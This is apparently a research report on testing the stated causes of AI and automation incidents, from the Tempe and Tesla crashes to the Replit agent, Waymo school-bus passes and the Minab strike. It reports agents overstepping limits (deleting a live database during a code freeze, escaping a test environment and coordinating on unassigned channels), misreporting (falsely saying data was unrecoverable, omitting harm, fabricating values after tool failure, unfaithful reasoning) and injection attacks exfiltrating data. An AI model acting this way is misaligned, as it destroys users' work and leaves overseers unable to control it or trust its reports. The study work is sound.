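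### A Tesla with nobody at the wheel

The first account of the Tempe crash was wrong about why an automated system failed, but the first account of a crash near Houston was probably wrong that such a system had been driving at all. On April 17, 2021, a Tesla left the road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing two men. Local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. Their statement drew widespread coverage and raised questions about Tesla's driver-assistance systems, according to Shepardson and Jin.

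The police had some reason to believe that no one was driving, because rescuers found the driver's seat empty and the driver's body in the back, but this did not show that the seat was empty before the crash. In May the NTSB (2021) published early test results from a similar car and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. By October the NTSB (2021) had examined the crashed car's data recorder and damaged steering wheel, and reported that both front seats had been occupied.

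The final report, in February 2023, found that the driver had probably been at the wheel during the crash and moved to the back seat afterwards, according to a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Driver in mysterious Texas Tesla crash apparently moved to rear seat*. Fortune (2023) reported that Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, could not have worked on that street because the street had no lane lines.

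According to Electrek, investigators also ruled out Tesla's cruise control, which can manage speed without steering. In their tests, it would not take a car above about 30 mph on that road, and it accelerated more gently than the crashed car had. The NTSB attributed the crash to speeding and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

The investigators tested predictions that followed from the explanation "the car was driving itself," and the predictions failed, which is strong evidence against it. The investigation took almost 22 months. Anyone compiling statistics on self-driving deaths during that time would have had to decide how to handle a case that probably did not belong in them.

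### The Apple Card complaints

Investigators can also reject an explanation while confirming the facts behind it. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was ten times his wife's. Many people concluded that the algorithm setting the limits discriminated against women.

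New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the Apple Card. Couples could compare only their own credit limits, but the department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published in March 2021, found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly. Men and women with similar credit histories generally received similar results, and spouses who shared their money could still have very different credit histories in their own names.

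The regulator was applying lending law, which limits what its finding can show. If a wife has a thin credit record because the couple's loans have always been in her husband's name, a bank can treat her the same as a man with that record and still give her much less credit than her husband. The evidence goes against the claim that the program treated similar men and women differently, but the 400,000 applications can't show whether credit histories are a fair basis for lending.

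### The flash crash and a second official explanation

Official explanations can also change. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. An early rumour was that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million". Twelve days later, the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported finding no evidence of a typing error.

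Their full report that September began with a large investor's automated program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling pace by trading volume, without regard to price or time. As high-speed traders passed contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, and few people would call them AI today, but the case raises the same problem of explaining how automated systems interact.

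In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same market. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would react to demand or supply that did not exist. The CFTC, one of the two agencies behind the 2010 report, alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, although that report had not mentioned him.

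Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. The plea establishes what he did, but it is weak evidence that his orders caused the crash. He had used similar tactics on many days when no crash followed. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They thought the large selling program, in an already nervous market, was a better explanation. Sarao's part in the crash therefore remains in dispute.

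### How the first accounts compare

Set against the official findings, the four first accounts did best on whether an automated system was involved and worst on completeness:

| First account | Facts right? | AI or automation involved as described? | Named cause really a cause? | Complete enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: a pedestrian stepped out of the shadows | Partly | Yes | Partly; her crossing contributed, but the crash was avoidable | No |
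| Spring: the Tesla had nobody at the wheel | No | No | No | No |
| Apple Card: the algorithm discriminated against women | Yes | Yes | No, on the regulator's evidence | No |
| Flash crash: a trader mistyped an order | Partly; the fall was real | No | No | No |

These four cases do not show how often first accounts are wrong about causes. They are famous partly because the explanation changed, and early accounts that an investigation confirms rarely make the news. Officials also choose which incidents to investigate. The NTSB examines only a small share of road crashes and prefers those that are severe or raise new safety questions, and these are probably harder to explain than the average crash.

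### How far trained investigators agree

Judging first accounts against official findings assumes that another competent team would have reached much the same conclusions. Researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly in hospitals than in AI.

*Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (Smits et al., 2009) compared two analyses of the same 300 reports. Experienced analysts had first analysed 2,028 events in 30 hospital units, using a method for tracing events to their root causes, and 300 of those reports were then analysed again. The study compared how the two analyses described the root causes and how many they found in half of these reports, and how the analysts classified the causes in the other half.

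| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of root causes | 54% agreed, 17% partly agreed, 29% did not agree |
| Number of root causes | Kappa of 0.46 |
| Broad category of cause | Kappa of 0.71 |
| Detailed category of cause | Kappa of 0.63 |

Smits and colleagues considered the method reliable, which seems fair for sorting causes into categories, but finding the causes was harder. Almost three in ten descriptions did not match, although both analysts had worked from the same report. Two teams who collected their own evidence might agree less, because they would interview different people, or more, because they could fill gaps that a written report leaves.

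Aviation research shows a similar difference between sorting causes that have already been identified and finding them in reports. Many aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, whose categories range from pilots' errors to organisations' decisions. Ergai and colleagues (2016) asked 125 safety professionals to sort 95 causes into its 19 categories after two days of training, and judged the results reliable. However, the researchers had already extracted the causes from accident reports and chosen five for each category. When Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a military version of the system on real incident reports from an Australian air traffic control unit, agreement was low for both broad and detailed categories.

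### Finding what the method looks for

When investigators share a method, it can lead them all to the same kind of cause and hide uncertainty that disagreement would have revealed. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight Swedish investigation manuals and argued that each manual's accident model shapes what investigators look for, and so what they find and recommend. Because they studied manuals rather than completed investigations, they could explain how this bias could arise but not measure how often it changes a conclusion.

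Tempe is an unusually clear example because two sets of investigators worked on the same crash and shared much of the evidence. The police were deciding whether to seek criminal charges, and their report focused on a person. The NTSB had a duty to improve safety, and much of its report concerns safety culture, which has its own checklist of policies, risk management and training. Investigators who start with that checklist are likely to find some weakness in almost any company that has just had a fatal crash.

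The danger is treating every weakness as a cause. Uber did not give the supervisor a drug test after the crash, contrary to its own policy. This is evidence of careless management, but it cannot have caused the crash. The decision to have only one person in the car is much more likely to have been a cause, because a second person might have noticed the supervisor's phone or the pedestrian.

### What an official finding can settle

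The most reliable parts of an official report are its measurements and physical evidence. A reporter would find it very hard to obtain evidence such as the timing of the software's labels in Tempe, the bent steering wheel in Texas or the credit terms of 400,000 applicants, and anyone who disputes it needs evidence of similar quality. An official finding that rules out a cause also deserves considerable trust if the investigators tested that cause directly, as they did with Tesla's cruise control.

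The statement of probable cause should be read with more caution, because it compresses many findings into one sentence and the investigators' judgement about which cause to put first depends partly on their purpose. Someone trying to prevent another crash like the one in Tempe should also read the contributing factors and recommendations. A database editor should record all the causes the NTSB listed, because entering only "distracted operator" would misattribute the crash.

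Some findings within a report also have stronger evidence than others. The NTSB had simulations and track tests of what Volvo's emergency braking would have changed, but it had no comparable test for Uber's safety culture, and one would be hard to design.

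## Testing the named cause by rebuilding the incident

Track tests of Volvo's brakes helped explain the Tempe crash because engineers could stage the crash again with one thing changed. Such tests are much easier to run on software, and researchers have begun to use them to check public reports about AI agents. Many of those reports rely on weaker evidence, including the agent's own explanation of what it did.

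### An agent's account of its own failure

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2025) repeated this explanation in the summary at the top of its story and added that empty database queries had set off the panic.

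The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, worked when he tried it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide lists database changes among what a rollback reverses. Lemkin could therefore check this simple claim and find it wrong, but nobody could check the agent's claim that it had panicked.

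The confession also didn't mention Lemkin's complaint that Replit did not cleanly separate an app's development version from its live one. This may be the most useful cause to identify, because with separate databases the same commands would have destroyed only test data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes the deletion, the ignored instructions and the false claim about rollback, but not the shared database. Someone relying on that page would probably ask for a more obedient model and might never think to separate the databases.

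Agents often omit or deny harm in their final messages. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 harmful sessions (37%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77 of 136 (57%). Nobody had asked these agents for a cause, but they were unreliable even on the easier question of what had happened.

Some of these omissions may come from ignorance, since an agent that did not notice a problem can only guess at it afterwards. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tampered with the material that agents received, then examined the full records of 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed without the tampering. In 27 of those runs, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

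*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. A booking tool that cuts records short without an error message, as the hotel's may have done, is therefore a likely source of confident but false explanations.

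Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators look there for why the model acted as it did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4. According to research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length mention their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time.

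A model's reasoning may not reveal why it changed its mind. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning models gave when they answered the same question in opposite ways. Pieces of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as pieces that led to the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. Pressure may make explanations worse. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) finds that agents under pressure to reach a goal shift from applying the rules to justifying their actions, while their explanations remain fluent and plausible.

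These explanations still have some value. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that when models were asked how to edit an input so that their own decision would change, larger models suggested edits that worked more often. It also found that a prompt can make explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful. An agent's account is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. Anthropic tested one this way when it reran the Claude Mythos 5 incident with edits, and the results contradicted the model's stated belief.

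### Why a plausible diagnosis needs a test

Investigators who distrust the agent can have a person or another model read the full record of the session. This gives a better account of what happened, but a coincidence can look like a cause in the record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a large collection of simulated attacks on agents. Responses from outside services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks. This is almost no evidence that agents trust such responses too much, because the designers had put the attack in such a response in 84.6% of the test cases that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could label.

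Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes a similar weakness in everyday work in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026). Palcuie says Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for causation when it looks for a root cause.

A better check is to act on the diagnosis and see whether it helps. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, took 62 failed runs by agents working in the simulated back office of an online shop. They asked each of 13 models to name one step in each run and a replacement for it. They then restored the simulation to the moment before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent carry on, five times. Because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway, they also restarted the agent from the same point with its original action, as a placebo. When they restarted runs at random steps without changing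 anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded.

In one of these runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. After seven models rewrote the email, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. Its diagnosis was just as specific, but the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five when the researchers left the refund unchanged.

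The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo, so models can help diagnose failures. Agreement between models was a poorer guide to the cause. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them, though the gaps between the models were small enough to be chance. Correcting a step can also repair a run even if that step wasn't the root cause, since a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

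*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of single answers from a model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When the agent changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30. The agent typically ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. They also gave another model three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would matter. For now, running the experiment seems more reliable than examining the model's internal activity.

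### Turning the Replit report into an experiment

Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI that applies this kind of test to public reports. Agents do most of the work, and each replication costs about $3.28. For the Replit incident it went as follows:

1. Write the report as a claim. The task is to fix a bug, the environment is a code repository under a code freeze, and the hazard is a test suite that uses the live database. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of live records. A "claim card" ties each part to a sentence in the report.
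2. Build the incident. A user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives in a demonstration app. The test suite deletes and recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. Everything is synthetic and offline.
3. Build the matched control, a copy that differs only in lacking the blamed cause. The bug, the freeze and the reason to run the tests all remain, but the tests now use a temporary database.
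4. Check both versions. A scripted reckless agent must cause the harm in the incident version and must fail to cause it in the control. A model from another company checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, without any pressure that the report does not mention.
5. Run five current models three times each in both versions.
6. Let code judge the harm. For Replit, it looks for missing records in the database. The agent's final message plays no part, so a false denial or a false confession cannot affect the result.
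7. Compare the rates of harm in the two versions.

Wang and colleagues began by choosing the shared database as the cause to test, although the agent blamed panic and the incident database emphasized the ignored instructions. This is a good choice because an experimenter can add or remove a shared database, and so could Replit. But the result is not direct evidence for or against the other explanations.

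### What the numbers mean for one incident

In the Replit replication, current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Wang and colleagues do not give the exact count, so suppose it was 8 of 15. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce such a split if the database arrangement made no difference. In that case, the eight harmful sessions could have been any eight of the 30. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose eight sessions from 30, and in 6,435 of them all eight come from the incident version:

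p = 6,435 / 5,852,925 ≈ 0.001

A split this lopsided would arise by chance about once in 900 experiments. If seven sessions had been harmful instead of eight, p would be about 0.003 and the conclusion would be the same.

The test pooled results from five models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna wiped no records in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. In another comparison, GPT-5.6-sol wiped none in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped records in one of three. Most of the deletions probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The result is good evidence that a shared database can lead some current models to delete live data, but not that a typical model would.

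A run of harmless sessions also needs careful reading. If no harm occurs in n sessions, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives an upper bound on the true rate at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If the harm does not recur in 15 sessions, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is 3.84 / 18.84, or about 20%. For 30 sessions it is about 11%. A model that caused harm in 1% of sessions would have an 86% chance of causing none in 15. That rate would be a serious fault in a product with a million users, so failing to reproduce the harm does not show that it cannot happen.

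### What the 89% counts

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their replications, which is not the same as the share of stated causes that held up. Of the 244 incidents left after their source check, 199 were eligible because an action the agent chose had caused the harm and a rebuild would not require training a model. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and root cause, took the one or two best-documented incidents from each, and then added others. In total, they replicated 96 incidents, some more than once, for 108 replications.

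In the five models' main runs, 32 replications were "supported", 23 were "suggestive", 51 did not reproduce the incident and 2 had no usable control. "Supported" means the difference from the control remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. "Suggestive" means some harm occurred, but too little to pass that test. For example, three harmful sessions in 15, compared with none in 15 control sessions, gives a p-value of 0.11.

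The researchers then went back to the 51 failures. They tried older and weaker models, and if the replication itself seemed to be at fault, they changed it and ran it again. This produced harm in 39 more:

| Outcome | Replications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported with current models | 32 | 30% |
| Suggestive with current models | 23 | 21% |
| Harm with current models, but no control | 2 | 2% |
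| Harm only with older or weaker models | 23 | 21% |
| Harm only after changes to the replication | 16 | 15% |
| No harm in any version | 12 | 11% |

The first five rows add up to 96 of 108, or 89%. A replication counts if a single incident session caused harm, even if the model was old or the researchers had adjusted the scenario. For example, in one report an agent sent away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. None of the five current models repeated that mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, did, so the report counts toward the 89%.

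The changes to the replications were mostly reasonable. Three agents needed more turns to reach the harmful step, and eight replications lacked a product detail that the incident report had left out. In some of these eight cases, the real product automatically displayed images in the agent's reply, which sent private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The controls received the same changes, so the comparison stayed fair. However, the researchers kept adjusting each replication until the harm appeared or they ran out of changes consistent with the report, and reproducing the harm after several attempts is weaker evidence than reproducing it on the first.

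Some of the 32 supported results are weaker than others. Five had no control that differed from the incident only in the hazard. In another two, a malicious mail server copied every message, so an agent that sent any mail counted as causing harm. Excluding these leaves at least 25 supported replications, or 23% of the total. A cautious estimate is therefore that experiments with current models clearly supported the tested cause in 23% to 30% of replications. The remaining causes may well be right, but the evidence for them is weaker or missing.

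### How much depends on the setting

Across all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The control rate is low partly because a control passes its checks only if a scripted reckless agent cannot cause the harm in it, which left the models little opportunity to do so either. In the Replit control, for example, running the tests cannot touch the live records. The experiment mainly measures how often a model that encounters the hazard goes on to cause the harm. It could hardly have shown that a hazard was irrelevant, and none of the four outcomes in the main runs means "the named cause is false".

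Harm rates depended much more on the particular situation than on which of the five models was involved. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and the models differed in the remaining 39. The root-cause category explained 18% of the variation, so knowing that an incident's category is "wrong target" or "unchecked authority" gives only a rough idea of whether it would happen again. This is another reason to be careful with counts of causes in a database, even when the labels are accurate.

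The choice of model can still matter, because the 2% comes from comparing five models of roughly the same generation. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that all five had avoided. On 63 of the replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, while the five models caused harm in 15% to 35%. A company that blames an old model for an accident may therefore be partly right.

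### Changing one element at a time

Removing the hazard shows that it matters but not why the agent ran into it. To find out, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications that each model had repeated most reliably and changed one element at a time. Some of the changes added a note after each of the agent's tool outputs:

| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
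| Neutral note that does not mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for others |
| User's message restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note works like a placebo. It is as long as the full warning, so the difference in their effects must come from the content, not the interruption. In the Replit replication, the full warning tells the agent that the tests delete the live database. The changes involving rules and safe paths ran only on replications that had those rules or paths, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

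Repeating the rule helped only a little, whereas spelling out the consequence helped every model. In many of these cases, then, the agents seem to have missed the connection between an ordinary step and its result. One of the most common explanations of agent failures is that the agent ignored its instructions, but if that were the main problem here, repeating the rule should have helped a great deal.

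GPT-5.6-sol judged 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the pattern was similar. The agent never named the hazard before acting, even in the 64 sessions where it had already read something that revealed it, such as a list of empty placeholder files. An investigator therefore could not have found the cause by searching the agents' own text.

The researchers had models redo their choice at the harmful step. This test found several causes in many sessions, and it also showed which causes were common. In 94 of the 118 sessions with an identified cause, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. Another 42 sessions were more worrying, because the model repeatedly took the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. A further 14 sessions were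 rare slips, and 34 fitted none of these descriptions.

The true number of sessions with a cause of the kind tested is probably higher than 118. The researchers ran each choice only five times with a change and five times without it, and they counted a cause only if the two uncertainty ranges did not overlap. With so few runs, that happens only if all five unchanged runs cause harm and none of the changed ones do. A change that reduced the harm from four runs in five to none would not have counted.

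### Other ways to replay an incident

Investigators who have a recording of the original session can test the cause more directly by replaying the session with changes. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every point at which an agent calls a model or another tool, or chooses what to do next. A developer can then replay some of those points exactly as they happened and run the rest with new code. In one of the paper's six examples, an agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. The replay sends the same mistaken order to a trading tool with a spending cap, and the tool blocks it.

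This tests whether a missing safeguard was a cause, given the decision the agent made. Because the tool replays the model's recorded outputs, it can't test why the agent made that decision. In the hotel's case, it could show whether a confirmation step would have saved the 340 bookings, but not whether complete records would have led the agent to choose differently. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, safeguards and tests together and used simulated model outputs, so their six successes out of six show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform on real incidents.

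According to Wang and colleagues, Gensee used a live agent to reproduce part of the agents' escape from their test environment in the Hugging Face incident, but did not run a matched control. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier step, in which agents began to coordinate on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, a request for a missing key appeared there within about a minute, and 11 of these 35 stranded agents eventually made one. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

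The board was clearly enough to start the coordination in this setting. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from the same number of independent trials, because the agents could read one another's posts. The replication also fell well short of the reported harm, since no agent obtained a key and an offline test could not include OpenAI's own security flaws.

A copy restored from a recording may also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but when tools failed 20% of the time, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states. The saved files were identical, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the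 researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed the final result in their test, which involved no AI model, but they might in a real investigation. Investigators therefore need to compare a copy with the original run, not just with other copies.

### The gap between a possible cause and the actual one

A replication can only be as complete as the public report it is based on. Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with neutral assumptions and substitute current models for the original ones. If something in an unreported conversation triggered the agent's mistake, the replication may miss the cause completely.

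No model repeated the deletion by Amazon's Kiro in the cloud-computing version of the incident. The failed replication doesn't help settle Amazon's claim that AI was not to blame, because the reports describe the destructive command but little of what led up to it.

Different builders can also get different results from the same report. As a check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the test model, both sets produced harm at almost the same overall rate, in 11 of 30 and 11 of 33 incident sessions. However, they agreed on whether an individual incident would repeat in only 6 of the 11 cases. Some of that disagreement is chance, because each version ran only three times. The rest suggests that the overall rates are more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

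Running the same build more often does not show whether it copies the incident accurately, because a poor copy can still give consistent results. When GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the replications 30 more times each, those that had caused harm did so again and the rest stayed harmless. For an important case, it would be better to commission several independent rebuilds than to run one hundreds of times.

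The choice of incidents also limits the results. Public reports favour events that people think are worth writing about, and the researchers picked the best-documented case in each class. Causes named in thinly documented reports may be wrong more often, and those incidents are the hardest to rebuild. The models were probably not just recalling famous stories, however. Three models, shown the opening of each replication, identified the incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest.

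Even a perfect replication would show only that a cause can produce the harm. In the Replit replication, agents wiped the records by running a test suite. The original agent said it had run database commands without permission, which may or may not have meant running tests. Lemkin later found that Replit could not guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database. That makes the replication's mechanism more plausible, but it is not evidence of what happened during the code freeze. Replit's log of the agent's commands would be evidence. If the agent deleted the table with a direct command, the shared database would still be a cause, but the test suite would not.

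## What wrong causes cost governance

If the Replit agent deleted the table with a direct command, a company that responded by repairing its test suite would have spent money without fixing the fault. Regulators, courts and research funders can make the same mistake with more at stake. Nobody has added up the damage from such mistakes, so for most of the cases here there is a record of the decision but only an argument that it did damage.

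### A repair that left some causes in place

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. In a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributed this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would stay stopped.

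The explanation is specific, and the timing supports it, because the first known case came within days of the release reaching most of the fleet. But a lawyer for the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo's November 5 letter about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall.

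One later case probably had a cause that the update could not remove. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes these events but does not yet give a probable cause.

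In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew about happened after the update. But the period after the update was much longer, which weakens this evidence against it. The first known case came eight weeks before Waymo finished updating the cars, and the new inquiry opened almost a year after they were updated. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period and 60 of every 100 incidents came after the update, then for each 100 incidents the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to about 1.2, although school holidays would explain some of the drop.

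Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations doesn't settle the matter either, because police do not cite every violation, and Waymo's first known case led to no citation.

On this evidence, Waymo named a real cause but not the only one. The incomplete diagnosis prolonged the risk to children but did not lead to injuries. Waymo reported no collisions before the recall, and none occurred on January 12.

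### The moral crumple zone

People could easily blame the worker in Michigan. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a person working beside an automated system can take the blame for its failures and protect the system and its maker, even if that person had little control over the system.

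The worker's answer was a real cause, since the car would probably have stayed where it was if the worker had answered "Yes". But Waymo's system allowed one wrong answer from a worker in another state to send a stopped car past a school bus. Retraining this worker would not prevent another from making the same mistake with the same result. School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo told a local broadcaster it was working with the school district on tests to better understand the lighting patterns of stop arms, so trouble recognising the signals may also have contributed. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, which suggests that some of the causes had nothing to do with automation.

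Criminal law can concentrate blame in the same way. After the Tempe crash, the courts convicted only the car's safety driver. Treating that conviction as a remedy would be a policy error, even if the conviction was just, because Uber could have put another unmonitored person in the same seat.

### When the AI takes the blame

Blame can also shift from people to software. On February 28, 2026, an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, many of them children. Early reports said that Claude had helped choose the target. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes a targeting system only as "reportedly implicated" and mentions that the military may have relied on outdated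 data.

The claim about Claude soon weakened. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information.

"Human error" was also an incomplete explanation. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials described the findings to American reporters in September. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI as causes. An American analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site was no longer military, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to flag outdated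 information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

Each explanation leads to a different response. Removing Claude from Maven would leave the old data in place. Disciplining the officers who approved the strike would leave the analyst's note where nobody planning a strike could see it. Connecting the two databases, and deciding whether the staff or the software must check the age of the data, would address the problems the officials described.

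Blaming a single culprit can also let others avoid responsibility. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the attack could not be reduced to a "blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), an opinion column in The Irish Times, accused AI companies of blaming their models for acting within limits that the companies' own staff had set.

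How much the early claim about Claude harmed governance is debatable. It fed a wider debate about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, which *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covered in March, but there is no public evidence that it changed a decision. Maven's part was still unresolved in late October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The best verdict on Maven's exact role is therefore "cannot be determined".

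### Who answers for an incident

In a broader study, *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined who responds after an AI incident, and how. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 attached reports from the AI Incident Database, sorting the incidents by who had developed the system, who had deployed it and whom it had harmed. They then closely read the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

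The editors meant to collect official responses from the companies involved, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. None of the five explained the failure in enough technical detail for others to learn from it. The other 158 covered reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from a company.

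Those comments often blamed a user or another company. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adapt it to their own practice. If a court blamed the hospital's changes without testing whether they caused the errors, the hospital could pay for a fault in the product. Testing this would require comparing the adapted and original versions on the same patients.

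Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with a response. The first gap is small enough to be chance (16 incidents, against about 22 expected). The second is too large for that (14 incidents, against four or five expected), but part of it may reflect timing. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, when deepfakes were becoming common, and deepfakes make up 80% of the incidents in which neither party is known.

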